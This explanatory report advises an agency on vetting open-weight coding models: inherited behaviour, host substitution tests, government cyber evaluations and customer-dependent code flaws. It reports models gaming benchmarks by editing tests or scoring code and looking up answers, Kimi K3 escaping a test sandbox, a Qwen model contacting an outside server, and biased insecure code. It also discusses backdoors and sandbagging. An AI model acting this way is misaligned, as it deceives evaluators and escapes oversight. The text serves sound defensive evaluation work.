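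Behaviour can also pass between models through training data that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no mention of cats. The second model sometimes showed the same obsession, an effect they called subliminal learning. A recipient who read such training data would find nothing wrong with it.

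The effect seems to depend on the two models being closely related. Cloud and colleagues found it strongest when the model that produced the data (the teacher) and the model trained on it (the student) shared a base model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found a similar pattern when using inheritance to detect hidden quirks. It trains a trusted student on a suspect model's outputs and checks whether the student confesses to the suspect's quirk. A student with the same pretrained base but different later training still showed most of the effect, while a smaller Llama model showed much less. The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of all the model's weights.

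In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT reported that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not pick up DeepSeek's censorship when CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach it financial reasoning. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one about somewhere else. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models from other companies scored the answers. On the core political questions, DeepSeek's scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 45 points out of 100. Every student model stayed within one point of the model it was built from.

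This is consistent with the work on subliminal learning, because the teacher and student had different base models. Gorlla says the earlier research predicted the result. The training data also contained nothing sensitive about China, so the student had no censored answers to copy. Semafor adds that CTGT studied only one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. Gorlla says the company will next try a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family such as Qwen, which would be a much harder test.

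CTGT also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells distilled models, and Gorlla told Semafor that fear of inherited censorship has made financial firms hesitate over models based on Chinese releases. CTGT doesn't use Chinese models in the ones it sells, but it could still benefit if customers worried less about distillation. It has published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test.

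The agency should therefore ask the fine-tuner which model it started from and which models produced the training data. If one of these teacher models has the same base as the coding model, harmless-looking data is weak evidence that the coding model did not pick up the teacher's behaviors. The agency would have to test the coding model for those behaviors directly.

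## Checking that a host serves the model it names

Even if the agency has verified the fine-tuner's signature and is satisfied about the model's parentage, it doesn't know what its host runs, because the signature covers files and the host returns only text. A lineage test won't settle this either, because it is designed to keep recognising a model after fine-tuning or quantization. The agency needs to detect those changes, among others, because any of them could make its earlier test results inapplicable.

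### Why one name can cover different behaviour

A host may serve the wrong model by accident. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report that the server in LM Studio, a program for running models, ignored the model name in a request if only one model was running. A host may also run an older version, quantize the weights, or add its own system prompt (standing instructions to the model).

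Decoding settings, which control how the host picks each token, also change the answers. One setting, the temperature T, divides the model's scores for the possible tokens before software turns them into probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at T = 1 have probabilities of 94 and 6 percent at T = 0.5. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens or penalise words the model has already used. When Moonshot investigated strange benchmark scores that users had reported for its Kimi K2 Thinking model, it found that wrong decoding settings caused a significant portion of them, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

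Sometimes the fault is in the serving software. A chat template is a file that arranges a conversation in the format the model learned in training, and an outdated one can stop the model from using its tools properly. For this reason, *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from vLLM, another program for running models, advises Kimi K2 users to get a copy of the model with a newer template.

In most of these cases the host still runs the model it names. In substitution, the host answers with a different model, usually a cheaper one, while charging for the one the customer chose. Researchers disagree about whether quantization counts as substitution. Zhu and colleagues count a quantized copy as a substitute, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts it as the same model at a different precision. Whether the host discloses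 the change matters more to the agency, because the agency can test a quantized model if it knows about it.

### Comparing two batches of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a standard statistical question: do the host's answers come from the same probability distribution as those of a trusted reference copy? The tester sends 20 to 25 prompts to both, about ten times each, and calculates

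D = S(host, host) + S(reference, reference) − 2 · S(host, reference)

S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, based on the share of positions in the text that hold the same character. A model that picks its tokens at random gives varied answers, so two batches from the same model won't match exactly, but their three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If two host answers agree at 26 percent of positions on average, two reference answers at 20 percent, and one of each at 19 percent, D is 0.08. To check whether chance could explain a value that large, the tester computes D many times for pairs of batches that both come from the reference.

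When the researchers quantized or watermarked models themselves, the test had a median detection rate of 77 percent. It also detected fine-tuning on program code from answers to prompts unrelated to code.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, through which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Each endpoint was one model offered by one company, and each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the common 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon Bedrock. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together, and states that no host saw the results before publication.

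In one example of the differences the test detects, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year all three times it was asked to continue a paragraph about a book, while the reference copy's answers varied. By the researchers' measure, Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The agency can't tell from a failed test what the host changed or whether the change did any harm. On a coding test, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on three "shadow APIs", which resell access to other companies' models, and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones. The paper also warns against treating a pass as a certificate, because a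 pass covers only the samples tested.

### Ranking the host's answer

A host could notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times and give that customer better service. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt to the host only once and uses ordinary questions from real users. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. The researchers used 100.
2. The tester sends each prompt once to the host and 100 times to a trusted local copy of the model.
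3. Software scores every answer by how unexpected its wording is to the local copy. For each token in the answer, it sorts the vocabulary from most to least likely and notes the token's position. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
4. The software ranks the host's answer among the 100 local answers to the same prompt.
5. A statistical test checks whether the ranks from all the prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

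The rank is

r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number of ties) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties fairly. If the host's answer scores higher than 62 local answers and ties with 4, and U is 0.5, then r is 0.64. An honest host's answer is effectively one more answer from the local copy, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

This invented example uses only five prompts, with the ranks sorted from lowest to highest:

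| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest | ω² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even spread | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.017 |
| Host A | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.025 |
| Host B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.841 |

The last column measures how far n ranks are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With five prompts, an honest host would exceed about 0.45 only 5 percent of the time, so Host B fails. Its answers are consistently more surprising than the local copy's, as they would be if another model had written them. But a higher temperature could produce the same pattern, so the tester has to match the host's settings before running the test.

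Zhu and colleagues tested the method on hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average was 39 to 64 percent, and each model's average was higher than with Gao and colleagues' test. For 8-bit versions it was 5 to 13 percent, hardly better than the 5 percent of honest hosts that the test would flag by chance. On programming prompts, which the agency would want to use, the average for one of the 4-bit models fell from 39 to 14 percent. Hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, at 86 to 90 percent.

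The researchers also tried both methods on real hosts, and both found clear deviations in a small Llama model served by Nebius and Novita. The methods gave different results for a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, which Gao and colleagues' test flagged every time. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service only 21 percent of the time.

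### Why token probabilities help

Other methods are even less sensitive to quantization. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style failed to detect quantization. Asking a model its name didn't reveal its size, version or precision either. This is not surprising, because a quantized model usually keeps the same style and gives the same name.

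Token probabilities can show much smaller changes. Suppose the local copy gives the next word a probability of 62 percent and the quantized version gives it 58 percent. If the host reports probabilities, one request shows the difference. A tester who sees only text would need more than a thousand answers to the same prompt to detect it reliably from that word alone. The tester still has to allow for small differences, because the same weights produce slightly different numbers on different hardware and software. Many hosts report probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or none at all, and the tester has to trust that the numbers come from the model that wrote the answer.

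### When only some requests go elsewhere

A host that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model saves money and leaves 90 percent of the answers untouched. The tester also doesn't know the host's exact settings, and an honest difference in temperature may change the whole batch more than a few substituted answers do. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this situation. It gives each answer a score that measures how surprising the claimed model finds it, compared with what the model would expect of its own writing:

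z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The sums run over the tokens in the answer. A token's surprise, s, is the negative logarithm of its probability. H and σ² are the average and variance of the surprise at that point, calculated from the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Answers that the claimed model generated usually score near 0.

The tester then finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This cancels most of the effect of honest settings, which affect every answer, but a substituted answer still stands out. The tester then counts the answers that score above 3. To set the limit for this count, Mei and colleagues generated answers with the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, penalties, precisions and a default system prompt. For each configuration, they found the count that an honest batch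 would exceed at most 5 percent of the time, and they used the largest of these counts as the limit. For one set of long answers, the limit was 5 out of 200, so the test would flag a host with six or more outliers.

The test's false-alarm rate had to be at most 10 percent for every honest endpoint. Among 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest, the highest rate was 6.9 percent. If the range of settings had not included the penalties, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27 percent of the time on short answers.

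The table gives the detection rates when a host claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but sends 10 percent of 200 requests to another model:

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Qwen release, from a third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Previous Qwen release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
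| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

When the claimed model was Gemma-4-31B-it, the rates were between 89 and 100 percent. The zero in the table is a serious gap. Even when a quarter of requests went to the substitute with that zero, the test caught it at most 7 percent of the time on long answers. Some hosts that use 4-bit weights also pass. The one Qwen host that openly adds its own system prompt usually fails.

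The 26 "honest" endpoints were labeled that way based on their documentation and a brief check of their settings, so nobody knows for certain what they were running. Mei and colleagues, who work at TokenRhythm Technologies, also report that the two older tests caught none of the 10 percent substitutions on short answers when they had to tolerate the same range of settings. The company adapted those tests itself, and independent researchers have not yet confirmed the comparison. A test costs less than 16 cents in host charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) that can run the claimed model.

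### Comparing scores between hosts

A distribution test may flag a change that makes no difference to the agency's work. The agency can instead check whether the model does its job as well on the host as on the developer's own service. Moonshot's first vendor verifier did this for tool calls, which are a model's requests to run a program or look something up. EvalScope's adapted version, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and checks the model's tool calls against the official service's record, comparing when the model calls a tool and what it sends.

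The agreement on when to call a tool is an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × calls made by both / (calls by official service + calls by host)

If the official service calls a tool in 500 conversations and the host in 480, with 450 in common, F1 is 0.92. A small drop can matter to the agency, because its coding model may call dozens of tools in one job and an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow.

Moonshot released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6. It checks the host's settings first, then image handling, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. It includes long answers because short tests can miss damage from quantization and faults in how the server stores earlier parts of a text. Running all the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few customers will run them often.

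Moonshot found a stark difference between its own service and a third party's on one benchmark, then tested more hosts and concluded that such differences were widespread. Its announcement gives scores for its own service, such as 98.4 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, but none for the other hosts, which makes the claim hard to evaluate, especially as Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers. Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard, which would let a recipient see how large the differences are.

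### Evidence the host can provide

If the host cooperates, the agency could get direct evidence of what ran. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't tamper with. It can sign a statement of which software it has loaded, and a customer can check the signature remotely. If the statement also includes the hash of the model's files, the customer can tell an 8-bit version from a 16-bit one without statistical tests.

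Memory is the main obstacle. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that large models exceed the protected memory of a single environment and usually run across several processors. Protected GPUs are still new, and support on other AI chips is inconsistent. Cryptographic proofs of a computation need no special hardware, but they are far too slow. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one system adds up to 15 minutes per token, so a 200-token answer could take 50 hours.

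Jin and colleagues propose spot checks instead. The host runs the model on ordinary hardware, records the model's internal state at intervals and gives the customer hashes of those records. Later the customer picks stretches of the computation at random, and a protected environment recomputes only those. If 5 percent of the stretches are false, checking 60 of them has a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one. The scheme requires a trusted hash of the original model and protected hardware that nobody has broken.

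Zhang and colleagues suggest a lighter check for services that show a summary of the model's reasoning. A trusted auditor trains a small add-on before the service launches that makes these summaries use words from a secret list slightly more often. The auditor can then count those words in any published summary, without further access to the host's systems. This authenticates only the summary, so a host could still have another model write the answer.

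### Testing the version in use

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass its tests at full precision and misbehave once the recipient compresses it. The agency should therefore evaluate the exact converted version it will use, with the same system prompt, settings and tools, and repeat this after each conversion. If it converts the model itself, it should record the hash of the converted files so it can later confirm that they are the ones in use. If a host does the conversion, the agency has to run its evaluation through the host, and the contract should require notice before the host changes the version or precision.

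The agency can also save the host's answers from the time of the evaluation. Gao and colleagues point out that earlier answers from the same service can be used as the reference, so the agency could repeat the equality test every month without running its own copy of the model. This would catch many changes, but probably not a move from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. To detect that, the agency would need token probabilities or evidence from the host.

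If the host passes, the agency has reason to apply test results for the named model to the one it is using, but it learns nothing new about what that model can do. If the published coding model contains a backdoor or is sandbagging, an honest host's copy and the reference copy will both reproduce that behaviour, so the two will match.

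## Evaluations of released models

Government institutes and security companies test many open-weight models within weeks of their release and publish the scores. Those scores may not apply to the agency, even if its host is honest, because the testers may, for example, have run a different version of the model or given it different instructions.

### A government test of GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model and reported its results in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the test set-up in enough detail for another recipient to copy much of it.

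CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not test the model through Z.ai's service or other hosts, and it warns that results there might differ, especially on safeguards. It ran the 8-bit (FP8) version instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its customers. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings for temperature, system prompt and reasoning length.

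CAISI checked this set-up by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics, and reproduced the results. A much lower score would have suggested a configuration error or damage from quantization. Neither test involves tools or long agent sessions, so the check could have missed faults that appear only in those conditions.

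For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. The prompt contains no mathematics, so a tester without it would have underestimated the model's mathematical ability.

CAISI combines the scores from different tests using a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

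p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it 91 percent of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. But the formula ranks the models in the same order on every task, which doesn't fit CAISI's own results on software.

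### Public and private tests

CAISI used two software tests. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 489 bugs from popular open-source projects, which the model has to fix. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, asks the model to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language and then runs hidden tests on the result. The scores are in percent:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
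|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 14 points on the public test and by 38 on the private one. The gap may be smaller on the public test partly because scores there are already high, which leaves strong models less room to pull ahead. But that can't explain why GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by less than 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one.

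The fixes for the public bugs are on the internet, so a model may have seen them in training. A private test removes that advantage while it stays private. But the table doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had memorised any fixes. Opus 4.8 also scored 26 points lower on PortBench, and rewriting a whole program is a different task from fixing a bug.

PortBench is also closer to the agency's work on old payment software. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own software test it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. An agency that relied on Z.ai's description could have chosen a model that was not good enough.

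Outsiders can't inspect the questions in a private test or repeat the scoring. The agency could write its own test from past maintenance jobs, provided the code was never public. It should hold back some questions for later models, because a host that receives them could store them, and they might end up in somebody's training data.

### Safeguards that stayed on

CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the closed American models without the filters applied to the public versions. GLM-5.2 has no such filters when a recipient runs it. But all the models kept the refusal training in their weights, and CAISI did not test any version with that training removed.

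This probably made little difference to the hacking scores. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. In biology, CAISI measured only how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The assessment therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on what GLM-5.2 could do in biology after further training. OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model had found the largest gains in that area.

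CAISI also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in e-mails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 published attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Automated attacks tailored to each model took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but less time than against the American closed models. This result matters to the agency because its coding model would read comments and files written by other people.

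### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which explains that they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which is running any code it chooses on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

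GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on the same benchmark in CAISI's earlier report. The difference is small compared with Kimi K3's lead, but it is a reason to compare models only within one round of testing.

The other main test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The evaluators gave each model initial access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

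| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which matters more to a defender than the average step it reached. Ten attempts are too few to say how often it would succeed, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent. As TechInformed points out, later steps also take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has not necessarily done half the work.

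UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks once someone directed it to and gave it access. The test used a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Attacking a well-monitored network would be harder.

The security company Irregular tested its own copy of Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. The model solved none of the harder tasks, which require finding new vulnerabilities in real software.

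These results may not hold for the next version of a model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A recipient of that model would still need to find out whether the abilities are gone or only suppressed.

### Why an unfamiliar model may score too low

In a broader study of open-weight models in July 2026, UK AISI wrote that its set-up probably underestimates the models' maximum ability slightly, because it made no special effort to draw that ability out. This gap between measured and maximum ability exists for every model, but it is likely to be wider for one that the testers have hardly used.

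Testers develop their agent software over months on the models they know best. Another model may have learned a different format for calling tools, or may need its earlier reasoning kept in its context. If the software doesn't support this, the model will fail at steps it could otherwise manage. The makers of closed models can also help testers. CAISI could test American models without their outer filters, but for GLM-5.2 it relied on public instructions such as the mathematics prompt.

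A fixed token budget can also put models that write more per step at a disadvantage. On PortBench, CAISI allowed each model 1 million weighted tokens, counting the tokens it writes in full and those it reads at a lower rate. A model that writes 5,000 tokens per step can therefore take at most 200 steps, and one that writes 10,000 can take at most 100.

These handicaps make the gap between open and closed models harder to interpret. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's finding that the gap was larger on some other tests than on its narrow hacking tasks. He takes this as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well, but weaker elicitation could produce the same pattern if the other tests depended more on the agent software. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with the makers of these models.

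A model's ranking can change with the software used alongside it. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, scoring 13 against 80 for Claude Mythos. The firm then paired Sonnet 5 with separate attack software. The Next Web reported in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* that the result undermined the firm's own ranking. A recipient who had ruled out Sonnet 5 as a threat because of its rank would have underestimated what an attacker could do with it.

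### When models cheat on tests

A score can also be too high because the model found a way around the task. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, counts any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the instructions didn't forbid it. Such a solution keeps the test from measuring what it should, whether or not the model could have recognized it as cheating.

NIST lists several cases that other evaluators found:

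- The research organisation METR saw models edit the tests or the scoring code, or find an existing answer that the scoring software used to check their work.
- Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When it blocked Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, performance fell by about 15 percent.
- On SWE-bench Verified, some agents searched a project's version history and found information about its later state, which could include the fix they had to write.

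Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating by writing versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

The final score doesn't reveal any of this, because the scoring software records a pass either way. Someone has to read the transcript, the record of what the model wrote and which commands it ran. Suppose the agency asks its coding model to translate an old payment program into a newer language. The model could pass every test by writing a few lines that call the old program and return its answer. Both the transcript and the code would show this at once.

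Cheating also distorts comparisons, since a model that follows the spirit of the task scores lower than one that exploits a loophole. Transcripts can also show that a score is too low, for example because a model failed when its tool calls had the wrong format. At 100 million tokens per attempt, transcripts are too long to read in full, but the agency can search them for obvious signs of cheating, such as access to the scoring files, and read a sample of both passes and failures.

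The tests need a secure environment. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of one of UK AISI's testing environments, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. A recipient that tests hacking ability should do so on machines with no route to its own network.

### Changing only the customer

These evaluations mostly left out who was asking. The agency's name would often appear in prompts to its coding model, and several security companies have tested whether such details change the code a model writes. In the basic test, they keep the coding task fixed, change the customer named in the system prompt, and compare the flaws in the resulting programs.

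CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, running the published weights directly to avoid a host's filters. The company combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer and sent each combination five times, for 30,250 requests. Another language model scored each answer for vulnerabilities. To check the scores, a human rated 85 answers, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

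CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when no customer was named and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

Each description received 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 percent of the time, or three or four times in 120 comparisons. The figure for Tibet is therefore weak evidence by itself. CrowdStrike also found significant increases for Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, which is stronger evidence because the Chinese government treats all three as sensitive.

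Booz Allen compared five models in May 2026: Qwen3-Coder from Alibaba, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and, from the United States, Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) counts more than 2,800 trials, in which the models wrote, audited or modified code. The main comparison set a prompt naming a US federal agency against a prompt naming no customer:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
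|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

The evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 runs, of which the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. An even split would leave about 200 per model, across all the tasks and customers. The country of origin also didn't predict code quality very well. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below the American one.

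Booz Allen also asked for software that a US agency might want but the Chinese government would oppose, such as a reporting app for Chinese whistleblowers. Among the Chinese models, average refusal rates ranged from 8 percent for DeepSeek to 80 percent for MiniMax, compared with 2 percent for Claude. Elsewhere in the appendix, Booz Allen says that models from every Chinese vendor always refused the China-related tasks and accepted matching tasks about Russia. This contradicts the measured rates, which seem safer to use.

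The third study looked at Qwen3-Coder alone. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, October 2026) describes how the company Hirundo asked the model to build a web service that stores users' secrets. Hirundo had it generate 190 versions for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one, then attacked the running services with ready-made exploits. Services for the American contractor were 19 percent more likely to be hackable than those for the Chinese one. The rates were 70 and 59 percent, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026).

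If all 190 services in each group are counted, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 11-point difference runs from about 1 to 21 points. In a smaller test with 70 services per prompt, the US contractor's services were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, even when both prompts included an instruction to follow good security practice.

All three companies have a commercial interest in their findings. CrowdStrike sells security software. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology work, and its report calls for a ban on Chinese models in government. Hirundo sells a treatment that retrains a model to remove what the company calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. None of the companies had an obvious reason to publish a study that found no difference, though this doesn't make their results wrong.

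### Why one study found 130 percent and another 19

The figures for Qwen3-Coder look contradictory until one checks what each company compared.

| | Booz Allen | Luria |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | US federal agency against no named customer | US defence contractor against Chinese defence contractor |
| Task | Several, including an internal administration tool | One web service that stores secrets |
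| Measure | Aggregate vulnerability score | Share of services that at least one attack broke into |
| Increase | 130% | 19% |

The difference in measures alone could account for much of the gap. Suppose programs for one customer have one exploitable flaw on average and programs for another have 2.3. The second average is 130 percent higher, but if every program has at least one flaw, an attacker can break into 100 percent of the programs in both groups. In Luria's study, the share of hackable services started at 59 percent, so even if every service for the American contractor had been hackable, the increase would have been only 69 percent.

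The comparison groups also differ. Booz Allen's figure compares prompts that name a US agency with prompts that name no one, and a model might write different code for any government, regardless of country. Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors comes closer to isolating the effect of nationality. The models may differ too, because Hirundo tested a 30-billion-parameter version and Qwen3-Coder comes in more than one size.

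The two results show an effect in the same direction, but neither can be used to confirm or contradict the size of the effect in the other. Checking that would require running both comparisons on the same version of the model and scoring the programs both ways.

### What a difference between customers can show

When only the customer's name changes and the difference is too large for chance, the name has affected the code, but the experiment doesn't show why. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then spread to unrelated tasks. Booz Allen likewise says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and it didn't see the models insert backdoors.

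Claude, an American model, also responded to the customer's identity, and its code improved by 18 percent when the prompt named a US agency. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic deliberately made Claude write worse code for everyone else.

Results can also vary between customers whose identity should make no difference. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), an academic study, varied the user's demographic details and counted between 34 and 71 security issues per persona in code from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against 48 for a neutral prompt. The highest count was 48 percent above the neutral prompt's, but the study found no systematic pattern. A tester should include several irrelevant customers, such as a restaurant and a football club, to see how much the results vary without any political reason.

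Luria also reports that after Hirundo retrained the model, the differences between customers disappeared, while the model still built working programs as often as before on ten other tasks. This fits the idea that political training caused the differences, but retraining changes many things at once. Luria writes that the earlier studies couldn't show where the behaviour came from, but CrowdStrike had already run DeepSeek-R1 without outside filters, which left the weights as the only likely source.

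Motive was also hard to establish in October 2026, when the Canadian developer Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model tried to send a short test text to a server in Beijing, but the isolated test environment blocked it. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers suspected the model was repeating a habit from training, when it may have routinely saved files on Alibaba's servers. Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

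The agency doesn't need to know the motive to block such a request, but it would be unlikely to discover the behaviour in a short trial. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* puts the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. By the 3/n rule, the agency would need to observe about 300,000 actions without such a request to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. Cutting off the model's access to outside servers is much easier.

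A test for insecure code is more practical. The agency would need about 300 programs with its name in the prompt and 300 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 59 to 70 percent. It could also leave its name out of prompts wherever the work allows. Either way, it should scan all the code, since models often write insecure code even when the prompt doesn't mention a sensitive customer. In tests by Veracode, which sells code scanning, 18 models produced vulnerable code 38 percent of the time on average, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*.

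If the two sets of programs are equally secure, that result applies only to the agency's own name, those tasks and the language of the prompts. Other conditions could give a different result. When CAISI asked the earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking about Chinese politics, the model's answers in Chinese matched about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with only 7 percent for its answers in English.

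## Fast adoption against longer vetting

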